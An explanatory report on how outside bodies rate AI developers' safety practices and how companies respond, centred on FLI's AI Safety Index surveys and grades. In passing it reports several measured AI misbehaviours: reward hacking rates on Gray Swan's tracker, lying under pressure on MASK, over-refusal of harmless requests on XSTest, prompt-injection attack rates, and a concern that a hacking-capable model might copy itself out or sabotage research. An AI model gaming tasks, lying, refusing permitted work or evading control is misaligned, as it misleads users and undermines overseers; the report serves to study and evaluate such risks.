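# How AI developers respond to outside safety ratings, and whether the ratings change what they do

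## Who rates AI developers on safety, and how can a rated company respond?

An external safety rating is a grade or score that an outside body publishes on an AI developer's safety or transparency practices. The developers rated build the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they mostly write their own safety rules. Twelve of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Since October 2023, when a Stanford-led group first scored developers on transparency, nonprofits, academics and individual researchers have rated this self-regulation. These raters cannot compel a company to answer questions, open its files or change anything, so a rating can only have an effect through the reactions of the company and the people it cares about.

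The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts gives letter grades on topics ranging from bug bounties to military contracts. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of SaferAI's method and scores twelve frameworks, none above 34%. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website *AI Lab Watch* in 2024, rebuilt it with a new scorecard in May 2025, and stopped maintaining it that September. In the table, an indicator is a single item on which a rater judges a company, such as whether it has published its whistleblowing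 policy.

| Rating | Who runs it | What it covers | Latest edition | What a company can put in before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit; seven outside experts grade | 37 indicators, nine companies | July 2026, the fourth | Answers to a survey |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI | 65 criteria for published safety frameworks | July 2026 | The framework itself |
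| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton | 100 indicators of disclosure, 13 companies | December 2025 | A report on its own disclosures |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Companies' work to avert catastrophic risks | Last update September 2025 | Its public documents |

Stanford's team asks companies for a report and gathers the material itself when a company doesn't provide one, as it did for six of the thirteen in 2025. Commitment trackers require less from companies, because they only record publicly whether developers keep their stated promises. They list each promise beside the company's later behaviour, usually without an overall grade that the company could try to improve. Stein-Perlman added a tracker of AI companies' commitments to his site in May 2024.

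These raters are not fully independent of one another. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, but its own panel did the scoring. To assess companies' safety research, FLI started with Stein-Perlman's list and added later papers. So when SaferAI and FLI both give a company's framework a low score, the two scores rest partly on the same evidence, and the company can change both by rewriting the framework once.

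A newer kind of rating measures what the models do rather than what company policy says. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, as iAfrica reported from a TechCrunch story. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google ranked at the bottom of that list but at the top of the one for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, against 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run or modify). Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological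 misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The nonprofit FAR.AI had already published a ranking of how well models' safeguards resist attack, announced that July in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Gray Swan has ties to the industry it evaluates. According to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile in Forbes's Bosnian edition, it sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia helped develop 12 new benchmarks that Gray Swan is releasing, but Nvidia's model still ranked last in the prompt-injection results.

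### One edition, from indicators to publication

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index is useful to trace step by step because FLI published nearly all of its working papers. FLI first chose the indicators, keeping 35 from the December 2025 edition and adding two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their AI. FLI keeps the list mostly the same so that it can compare editions. Companies therefore know most of the questions half a year ahead, which gives them their first chance to act.

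FLI then chose which companies to rate, relying mainly on Arena, a public leaderboard of model capability, as it stood on 11 April. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It selected Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. Companies do not apply to be included, and four of the nine received grades without returning a survey.

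FLI's staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from research papers, policy documents, interviews and testimony by executives, benchmark results, press reports, and the system cards that developers issue with new models to describe their tests and risks. Where they could, they used a company's own documents rather than secondary reporting, though they learned of some undisclosed practices from investigative journalism. At this stage, a company could influence its grade by publishing documents before the cutoff. Anything it published later could count only towards the next edition.

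The company survey is the one step that FLI designed for the companies' own use. FLI e-mailed it on 20 April, with 35 questions according to its method section and 34 according to the survey's introduction. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety frameworks and teams. Most are multiple choice, with room to explain. A company may skip any question, and FLI asks it to leave out confidential information because it publishes every response in full after grading. Answering also earns credit, since engagement with the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Part of the grade therefore reflects cooperation with FLI, and a careless company could earn that credit while a careful one declines to answer.

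The evidence went to the panel on 3 June. FLI had chosen the seven panellists, all academics and governance experts, for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Each gave letter grades in the domains they knew, on an absolute scale rather than by rank. The six domains included risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. FLI averaged the panellists' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. It kept individual panellists' grades confidential and set no fixed weights for the indicators, so a company cannot work out in advance how much one more disclosure would affect its grade. FLI's account of its method describes no role for companies after the evidence closes, and no step at which they see their grades before the public does.

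The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the grades in July. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. FLI also published the evidence sheets, the survey answers and a short list of recommendations for each company, under a heading that describes them as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would take more than modest effort, such as the advice that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. FLI gives an email address for feedback and corrections, so a company that finds an error can report it after the grade is published. In early December 2026, FLI's home page still listed the summer edition as its latest.

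### What a company can do about a grade

A rated company has six broad options, and it can take several of them at once.

- It can supply information, by answering FLI's survey, writing the report that Stanford's team asks for, or sending corrections. This costs staff time and commits the company to nothing.
- It can contest the grade: argue that the rater misread the evidence, picked the wrong indicators or has an agenda. FLI offers an opening for the last argument, since it campaigns on AI as well as grading it, and its home page sets the Index beside projects such as a "Pro-Human AI Declaration".
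- It can ignore the rating. From outside, this looks exactly like a company whose staff read the report closely and never mention it.
- It can disclose more, for instance by putting online a policy that its employees have had for years.
- It can change a practice, such as commissioning outside tests before a release when it used to commission none.
- It can change the policy under grading, usually its safety framework. The change can go either way. FLI's panel found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pause commitments, their promises to stop developing or releasing a model if safeguards are not adequate.

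A company that discloses more can look as though it has changed its practices, because raters learn about conduct mostly from what companies publish. Suppose a developer has let outside experts test its models for two years and first mentions this in a survey. Its grade may well rise even though neither its models nor its testing has changed. The disclosure does let outsiders check whether the testing continues. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It says it cannot assess the protection of model weights against theft at all, despite its importance, because companies seldom disclose what they spend on it.

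FLI separates what a company discloses from what it does most clearly in its ratings on whistleblowing. Separate indicators cover how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. A company can improve its rating for openness by publishing a policy it already has, without changing how it treats those people. Meta is the clearest example in the 2026 edition. Its policy scored reasonably for quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company, and for other efforts to suppress dissent.

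The ratings can detect different kinds of change. Stanford's index is designed to measure disclosure. SaferAI's scores track the wording of a policy, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice and that their method checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They also calculate that a company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 51%, against a median of 18%. A company could do this by editing a document, which would give outsiders a standard to hold it to later, but its conduct might not change. Gray Swan's results are closer to a measure of conduct because they don't depend on what a company says about itself. However, they cover only the model, and a prompt-injection rate doesn't show, for example, who inside the company can stop a release.

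Even a single rater's scores can be hard to compare over time, because a company's score can change when the rater changes its scale. SaferAI's post *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes its first ratings, which went up to five points and counted anything above four as strong risk management. By July 2025 the scale ran from 0 to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

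### How a rating might matter

Raters and their supporters describe four routes by which a published grade could affect a company, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies on reputation. FLI thinks competition may reward profit over safety, and its Index is meant to counter this by making practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Stelling and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Both groups publish ratings, which gives them a reason to believe this. They explain why ratings should work, but not how often they have.

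Employees can also use a rating to argue for changes inside the company. Someone who wants a stricter rule and is told it is impractical or premature can name a competitor that has already adopted it. Detailed ratings are more useful for this. For each of the 780 pairings of a company with a criterion, Stelling and colleagues give a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, which together come close to a list of edits. If ratings do influence companies this way, there will be little public evidence of it, because companies rarely explain which internal arguments led to a decision.

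The third route is law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. A rater who has already compared the frameworks line by line can show a regulator where they fall short. The law might also work against the ratings. SaferAI rewards specific promises, but a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to keep them vague, especially since, as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Laws also make it harder to tell whether a rating caused a change. FLI's evidence sheets for 2026 list provisions of the EU code and of state laws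 in California, New York and Illinois beside the corresponding indicators, so a company that publishes something to satisfy a statute may appear to be responding to its grade.

The last route is through customers and investors. Stelling and colleagues expect that investors could use an assessment to judge their exposure to AI risks, and that firms building products on a model could learn what liabilities they might inherit. Kolter has a narrower group of customers in mind for the Gray Swan tracker, namely firms that want to run an open-weight model on their own servers and need to know how it behaves before anyone adds safeguards. A table of attack rates would clearly help such a firm. A letter grade for governance is harder to use in a purchasing decision, though an investor worried about lawsuits or departing staff might find it more interesting than the attack rates.

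## Which companies answer the raters' survey, and what do the answers reveal?

Answering FLI's survey is the easiest company response to observe, because FLI names every company that returns it and prints the answers. Only OpenAI and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI in July 2025) answered in each of FLI's last three editions.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer | Survey period |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Unclear; probably xAI | Unclear | Unclear |
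| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta | 28 May to 17 June |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta | 13 to 31 October |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Sent 20 April; evidence closed 3 June |

It is hard to tell which companies answered the first survey, in 2024. In its July 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute describes that survey as longer than its successor and less focused on risk management, but its account of the survey doesn't name the companies that answered. The only clue comes from 2026, when the institute wrote that xAI had failed to submit "for the first time since the first edition". That probably means xAI had answered every survey until then, but it could also mean that xAI skipped the first one.

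The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't ask companies why they take part, and it reports missing responses without giving reasons. For Mistral, which wasn't in the previous edition, FLI's evidence sheet has only the words "None Received". Readers can't tell from this whether a company decided to ignore the survey or the e-mail reached the wrong person. A misdirected e-mail is hard to believe for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, because in December 2025 FLI publicly advised both of them, and Meta, to complete the survey as a way to improve. Meta did so in the next edition, but the other two did not.

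A company can score well without answering the survey. The Future of Life Institute published a sheet with its July 2025 edition that links to responses from three companies and lists "None" for the other four, including Anthropic. Anthropic still came first overall in that edition, with a score of 2.64 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It answered the next survey and scored 2.67.

### What FLI asks

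The longest part of the 2026 survey is about whistleblowing. FLI asks who receives an employee's report, whether investigators need management's approval, whom the policy protects, and whether the company's contracts could deter someone from raising a safety concern. Six questions cover outside testing of the company's latest model before release, including how much access the testers had and whether they could publish their findings. Three are about internal deployment, the company's own use of a new model. The last nine cover safety teams, safety frameworks and emergency plans, including one on whether the company has a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that several of these companies are trying to build.

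The survey's multiple-choice answers usually run from weaker to stronger practice. On how quickly the company must handle a whistleblower's report, they range from no deadline to deadlines for acknowledging the report, giving updates and reaching an outcome, plus a right to go to regulators if the company misses them. Staff who open the form can therefore see what FLI considers better practice, even if they never send it back.

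FLI asked the same questions in both 2025 editions so that it could compare answers. In December 2025 its reviewers complained that the companies' outside testers weren't truly independent, and in 2026 FLI began asking companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each tester. The testing section still lists GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were flagships in the previous edition, but OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai didn't name a model, so it's unclear which release its answers describe.

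### What companies disclosed

It is hard to prove that a company disclosed a fact in the survey before disclosing it anywhere else, but one of Google DeepMind's answers comes closest. The company told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2026 that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" (small amounts of further training) to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and its release, and that the model card summary, the public document describing the model, hadn't mentioned them. Google DeepMind still ticked the option for companies that describe all such changes in their documentation. It explained that it gives more detail in full reports like the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. FLI had graded Gemini 3.1 Pro as the flagship. The changes may well have been trivial, but an outsider reading the model card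 had no way to know about them.

OpenAI gave the most detailed answer about ties to outside testers. It listed three organisations as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deception, Irregular tested its hacking ability, and SecureBio tested its biological knowledge. OpenAI said these three had no governance ties to it, but left them off the lists for financial ties and commercial dependency. METR didn't evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, which OpenAI attributed to METR's limited capacity and a longer joint project. So the two government institutes were the only direct testers of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI described as free of all three kinds of tie. Gray Swan and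 FAR.AI, which tried to break the model's safeguards and now publish their own ratings, are on none of the lists.

When FLI asked Google DeepMind whether it had commissioned testers with no financial ties, the company answered yes, then explained that it pays testers for their time. It said that it vets their independence first and never makes payment depend on what they conclude. Somebody has to pay for the work, and payment doesn't make a tester's findings wrong, but it is a financial tie.

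The answers also show who controls what is published about these tests. OpenAI said that results of tests run before a release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Testers can publish freely only if they rerun their tests on the released model. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards, and publishes its own summaries of what the testers found.

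OpenAI also told FLI that outside testers finished testing its model after broad internal deployment, which FLI defines as many teams having access for normal use. It had given the same answer in December 2025. Testers who found a dangerous tendency would therefore have been reporting on a model that many teams were already using. OpenAI also said that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk.

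In the December 2025 edition, FLI asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI safe and under control. xAI answered "No", although it could have chosen "No, but we're working on it", as Z.ai did. Seven months later, xAI didn't return the survey.

### What they left blank or vague

The 2026 survey's section on internal deployment got the fewest answers. Five companies returned the form, but each of the section's three questions got only two answers, one of them always from OpenAI. Outsiders also have the least information about internal deployment, since a model used only by staff needs no public launch or system card. Companies gave fuller answers in December 2025, though not always more useful ones. When FLI asked which safeguards they required for internal use, one said only that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product and the type of harm. Another said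 it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments.

FLI also asks how many full-time technical staff work on safety. In both December 2025 and July 2026, only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams without giving a headcount, as did Meta when it joined. Google DeepMind left this question and the one about a plan for AGI blank both times. It has published plenty of safety research, so it has something to report, but perhaps nobody there thought the survey was the place to report it.

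Some answers look complete until one compares them with the question:

- Meta said in 2026 that it has a whistleblowing policy that isn't public. FLI asked why, and Meta replied that all its personnel can read the policy and that its code of conduct contains a summary, which isn't a reason.
- Meta also ticked a box saying that its policy covers violations of its public safety framework. Elsewhere in the same section it said it was still developing protocols for reporting such violations. Both can be true if a general policy already applies and a dedicated channel is on its way, but the tick alone would give a reader the wrong idea.
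- Anthropic and Meta both said that they had "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks. That option asks the company to state which parts are missing and when it expects to finish them. Neither did.
- Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented every safeguard that its framework and "the risks we have detected" require. A company that detects fewer risks can reach full implementation with fewer safeguards.
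- In December 2025 Google DeepMind had described its whistleblowing policy as public. The link led to Google's general code of conduct, and the answer mentioned several further policies that are internal.

Three of the five companies filled out the 2026 whistleblowing section. Only one gave any deadlines for investigating a report, and only two answered the question about non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the section by choosing "No changes since last year". Readers can look up Google DeepMind's earlier answers, but Z.ai had none, because it had chosen "Prefer not to answer" in both 2025 editions. Z.ai has now responded to three surveys without saying whether it has a whistleblowing policy.

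The companies aren't responsible for every gap in the answers. In the 2026 report, OpenAI's answer on whether it released the same version it had tested is word for word the same as Google DeepMind's, including the references to Gemini 3.1 Pro. FLI apparently copied the wrong text into the report's main table, so the table doesn't show what OpenAI said, although FLI also links to each company's response separately. In December 2025, OpenAI had answered that it released the same version.

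### The same companies, asked again

The survey is probably most informative when a company answers it more than once, because readers can compare the answers. In December 2025, for example, Z.ai said that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, had tested its model for "General Safety Issues" before release, and FLI praised it for letting outside testers publish their results without censorship. In July 2026 it said that it had commissioned no independent testing. The number of safety staff it reported also fell, from "20~30" to "10+". Its answer on AGI showed progress, from working on a plan to having an internal one, which it said it hadn't published because the field was changing quickly and many uncertainties remained.

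The company may not have halved its safety staff and stopped outside testing while drawing up a plan for AGI, though a literal reading of its answers suggests it did. The first headcount covered three teams, including one for post-training, which does much more than safety work. The second covered a single "Safety Center", and "10+" could mean 25 people. The question about testing asks for organisations with no financial or governance ties, and whoever filled in the form in 2026 may have read that more strictly. FLI doesn't publish any interviews with the companies about such differences, so readers have to guess at the reasons.

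The answers xAI gave about whistleblowing in 2025 are even harder to interpret. In the response it returned by 17 June, printed in FLI's July 2025 report, xAI said that investigators needed management's approval to open a case, employees couldn't report anonymously, and the policy covered four kinds of concern, including credible safety concerns where no specific rule had been broken. By 31 October, according to the December 2025 report, investigators could act on their own, even against senior managers, and employees could report anonymously, but the policy covered only violations of law. The policy may have become much stronger in two respects and much weaker in another in under five months, or a different person may have answered using a different document. The policy wasn't public, so nobody outside xAI could tell which.

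OpenAI has published its policy, which makes its answers easier to trust, and the answers are also more consistent. In all three editions it left former employees off the list of people its policy protects from retaliation, and it never ticked the box for reports about misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. In 2026 it added research collaborators, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers to the list. It has also objected every time to FLI's question about which forms of retaliation the policy explicitly prohibits, answering that the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as retaliation, "notwithstanding the way this question is worded".

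OpenAI's thinking on internal deployment did change. In December 2025 it pointed to its safety framework, which requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches, or looks set to reach, the "Critical" level of capability. In the 2026 survey it said that internal use already becomes a concern at the lower "High" level in cybersecurity, because a model that good at hacking might succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It also described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. OpenAI had already written publicly about the monitoring, so the survey only gathered that information in one place.

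### What answering does to a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts survey engagement as one of ten indicators in its Information Sharing domain. Its guidance to the panel grading that domain reserves an A for a company that, among other things, "fully cooperates with external evaluations", and an F for one that shows no credible cooperation. FLI also treats completing the survey as an achievement. In July 2025 it mentioned OpenAI's thorough answers among the things that set the company apart, and in December it listed completing the survey under "Progress Highlights" for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

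Survey engagement alone should have little effect on a company's overall grade. FLI sets no fixed weights, but if every indicator in the domain counted equally, survey engagement would make up a tenth of one of the six domains, or a sixtieth of the overall grade. Raising it from an F to an A would then add about 0.07 points. But Meta's overall score rose by 0.22 in the edition in which it first answered the survey, and xAI's fell by 0.52 when it stopped answering.

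The Information Sharing grades don't follow participation very closely either. The table covers the seven companies that FLI rated in all three editions and shows in brackets whether each one answered the survey.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- (no) | A- (yes) | B+ (yes) |
| OpenAI | B (yes) | B (yes) | B- (yes) |
| Google DeepMind | B (no) | C (yes) | B- (yes) |
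| xAI | C+ (yes) | C (yes) | D (no) |
| Meta | D (no) | D- (no) | D+ (yes) |
| Z.ai | D (yes) | C- (yes) | D (yes) |
| DeepSeek | F (no) | C- (no) | D- (no) |

Seven companies and three editions are too few to separate a small effect of answering from changes in the panel, the evidence and the indicators. At the bottom of the table, Meta rose when it started answering and xAI fell when it stopped, which fits the idea that answering helps. But Google DeepMind dropped from a B to a C in the edition in which it began to answer, and DeepSeek climbed from an F to a C- without sending anything.

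Answers can do more for a grade through the other indicators. FLI copies them into its evidence sheets wherever they are relevant, so the panel sees a company's description of its whistleblowing policy or outside testing alongside its published documents. A company can then earn credit for the first time for a practice it has had for years, and FLI's wording blurs the difference between disclosing a practice and improving it. In December 2025 FLI wrote that Google DeepMind "has improved governance and accountability mechanisms by sharing details about its whistleblower policy". Sharing details tells outsiders more about the mechanisms, but FLI offered no evidence that the mechanisms themselves were any better than they had been in July.

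Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from a D to a C- in that edition, while its Information Sharing grade fell. Disclosure alone may not explain the rise, because FLI reorganised its indicators at the same time. It moved the one on companies' lobbying over AI regulation from the governance domain to Information Sharing. Google had opposed several AI safety bills, directly or through industry groups, so the move could have caused both changes whether or not the company answered the survey.

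The panel can also reward claims that nobody has checked. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai ticked every element of emergency response that FLI listed, including a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. FLI then named "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among Z.ai's strengths. That credit may rest on the survey answers, which FLI has no means of verifying. OpenAI used the free-text box at the end of the 2026 form to describe its mental-health evaluations, a $2 million research grant programme and several policy papers, none of which FLI had asked about there.

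Answering honestly can also put a company at a disadvantage. In its 2026 evidence on how companies report serious incidents, FLI wrote that OpenAI has no policy of notifying governments, citing OpenAI's own survey answer. The entry for xAI, which hadn't answered the survey, was "No information found", even though xAI had told FLI in December 2025 that it had no such policy either. A panellist may well treat the two entries alike, but a company lawyer deciding whether to return the form could reasonably prefer xAI's.

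Z.ai's risk assessment grade fell from a D+ to an F in the edition in which it admitted to having no outside testing. A penalty for that answer can't fully explain why the panel was harsher on Chinese developers that summer, because Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which told FLI nothing, fell from a D to an F in the same domain.

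## How do companies dispute or dismiss a poor grade?

Companies rarely argue with a grade in public. Reuters asked all eight companies about the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. Two described their own safety work, one sent what looked like an automatic reply, and five didn't answer. After the July 2026 edition, Mistral, which came last, objected that FLI's method penalises companies that let others download their models. Anyone can check this objection against the evidence FLI published.

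### What companies told reporters

Kachwala gathered the December 2025 replies for Reuters in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*. The table lists each reply with the company's grade and whether the company had returned FLI's survey a few weeks earlier.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Returned the survey | Reply to Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | None |
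| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | Described its safety work |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Described its safety work |
| xAI | D | Yes | "Legacy media lies" |
| Z.ai | D | Yes | None |
| Meta | D | No | None |
| DeepSeek | D | No | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | None |

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company shares its frameworks, evaluations and research "to help advance industry standards", invests heavily in safety research and tests its models "rigorously". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". Neither spokesperson mentioned the company's grade or responded to FLI's main finding that no company had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

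OpenAI's description of its testing may well be fair. In July 2026 the panel gave it a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two panellists said its coverage of risks was the broadest. But OpenAI was defending its tests, while FLI's complaint was about its plans for control, so both could be right.

xAI's reply, "Legacy media lies", is weak evidence of contempt for the Index. xAI sent it to a news agency rather than to FLI, whose survey it had just filled in. Kachwala thought the reply seemed automated, and an automatic reply to reporters doesn't show whether anyone at xAI had looked at the grade. xAI's failure to return the next survey is better evidence that it had lost interest.

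Silence is even harder to interpret, because it didn't go with low grades. In its press release for that edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) named five companies as "stragglers", and four of them didn't comment to Reuters. Anthropic, which had the highest score, didn't comment either. The number of companies counted as silent also depends on the reporter's deadline. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, a shorter and apparently earlier version of the same Reuters story, lists OpenAI among six companies that "did not immediately respond".

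In July 2026 the press printed even fewer replies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* and an AFP story published by NDTV quote or paraphrase only Mistral's. Neither outlet reports asking the other eight companies for comment, so we can't conclude that they declined to reply.

Companies dispute, sometimes fiercely, the incidents that feed into a grade. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began grading companies on major safety incidents, and its evidence sheets include each company's defence. Google, for example, denied responsibility for Character.AI, a chatbot company that families have sued over their children's suicides, calling it "a separate company that designed and managed its own models". The families had also sued Google, arguing that its money, staff and technology made it a co-creator, and the parties settled several of the cases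 in 2026. FLI listed the lawsuits under Google DeepMind, and panellists cited them.

Meta made a similar defence in New Mexico, where the attorney general accused it of endangering children, partly by letting minors use romantic chatbots. Its spokesperson said the state was "cherrypicking documents". A jury later ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and a panellist cited the verdict.

Anthropic may have the best grounds for disputing a finding. The panel criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its Claude model and a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved, and the US military was still investigating when FLI wrote its report. FLI warned panellists that some of its entries on military use relied on contested or unverified reporting. Anthropic could have objected on those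 grounds, but that would have drawn more attention to the allegation.

### Does the Index penalise open-weight models?

Mistral told AFP that FLI's framework didn't suit its approach. It told Axios that the framework penalises open-source efforts like its own. Because its models are open-weight, it said, "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on that power because outsiders can examine them.

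At least four of the matters FLI grades do favour companies that keep control of their models:

- **Fine-tuning.** FLI looks at whether users can strip out a model's safeguards by training it further. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own platform can keep its filters on, while one that releases the weights would need tamper-resistant controls. FLI names no company that has released a model with such controls, so an open-weight developer can hardly do well on this indicator.
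- **Watermarking.** FLI checks whether companies mark AI-generated text and images so that others can detect them. Someone running a downloaded model can often turn the marking off. FLI found no watermarking at Mistral, but recorded a "Yes" for the three Chinese companies because Chinese law requires them to label such content.
- **Incident response.** FLI's survey favours companies that can quickly withdraw a model worldwide. Z.ai's claim that it can do so only covers the copies it runs itself, since anyone can download its best model.
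- **Outside testing.** FLI credits tests that outsiders carry out before release. It has no indicator for the scrutiny that follows when researchers can download a model, which is the benefit Mistral claims.

The user privacy indicator, by contrast, favours Mistral over Anthropic or OpenAI, because FLI considers whether customers can run a company's best model on their own machines.

Mistral's argument might also apply to the four sets of safety benchmarks, which don't include controls that a customer might add. But Mistral came last on all four, behind Z.ai and DeepSeek, which also release the weights of their best models. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, Mistral's model scored 0.40, DeepSeek's 0.78 and Z.ai's 0.94. Z.ai's score was the highest of the eight companies tested, ahead of OpenAI's 0.93.

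One result does support Mistral. On XSTest, which also penalises models for refusing harmless requests, its model scored 0.94, the same as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, while Z.ai's scored 0.46. Z.ai's high refusal scores may therefore be partly due to its model refusing too much. A business customer could reasonably prefer Mistral's model and add its own filters.

However, filters wouldn't help much with honesty. MASK tests how readily a model lies under pressure, and lower scores are better. Mistral scored 58.6, the worst of the eight, while Z.ai scored 15.8. Some of the gap may come from the age of the models. Judging by its name, the Mistral model FLI used, mistral-large-2512, was probably released in December 2025, while DeepSeek released its V4 after 11 April 2026.

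Mistral has less to complain about in the remaining domains. The table compares its grades with those of the other two companies that release their best models, and with those of Alibaba Cloud, which releases smaller models but keeps its flagship closed.

| Domain, July 2026 | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | F | D- | C- | C- |
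| Safety frameworks | F | F | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | F | D- |
| Information sharing | D- | D- | D | D |
| Overall score | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a safety framework, but it hasn't published one. Releasing open weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing a framework, since Meta has done both. A framework arguably matters more for an open-weight developer, because it can't take a model back once people have downloaded it. The Future of Life Institute also found no mention of biological or cybersecurity risk tests for Mistral's flagship model, and the panel wrote that the company's leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI. Customers can't make up for these failings by adding filters.

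Fine-tuning, watermarking and the benchmarks all belong to the current harms domain, which limits their effect on the overall grade. Mistral received an F in that domain, where the best grade for any company that releases its top model was a C-. If the panel had given Mistral a C- too, its overall score would have risen by at most about 0.28, to 0.61, counting the F as zero. Mistral would have ranked above DeepSeek but still failed, since a D- starts at 0.7.

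The overall ranking doesn't show whether companies lose points for releasing their models openly. The three that openly release their best models came fifth, eighth and ninth, but Alibaba Cloud and xAI, whose flagships are closed, came sixth and seventh. (The AFP story that NDTV published swaps two of the open companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.)

Meta's flagship was the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick in its December 2025 grade and the closed Muse Spark in 2026, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The rise fits Mistral's complaint, but Meta also answered the survey for the first time and published a more detailed framework. It got only a D- in current harms, where closing the model should have helped most directly.

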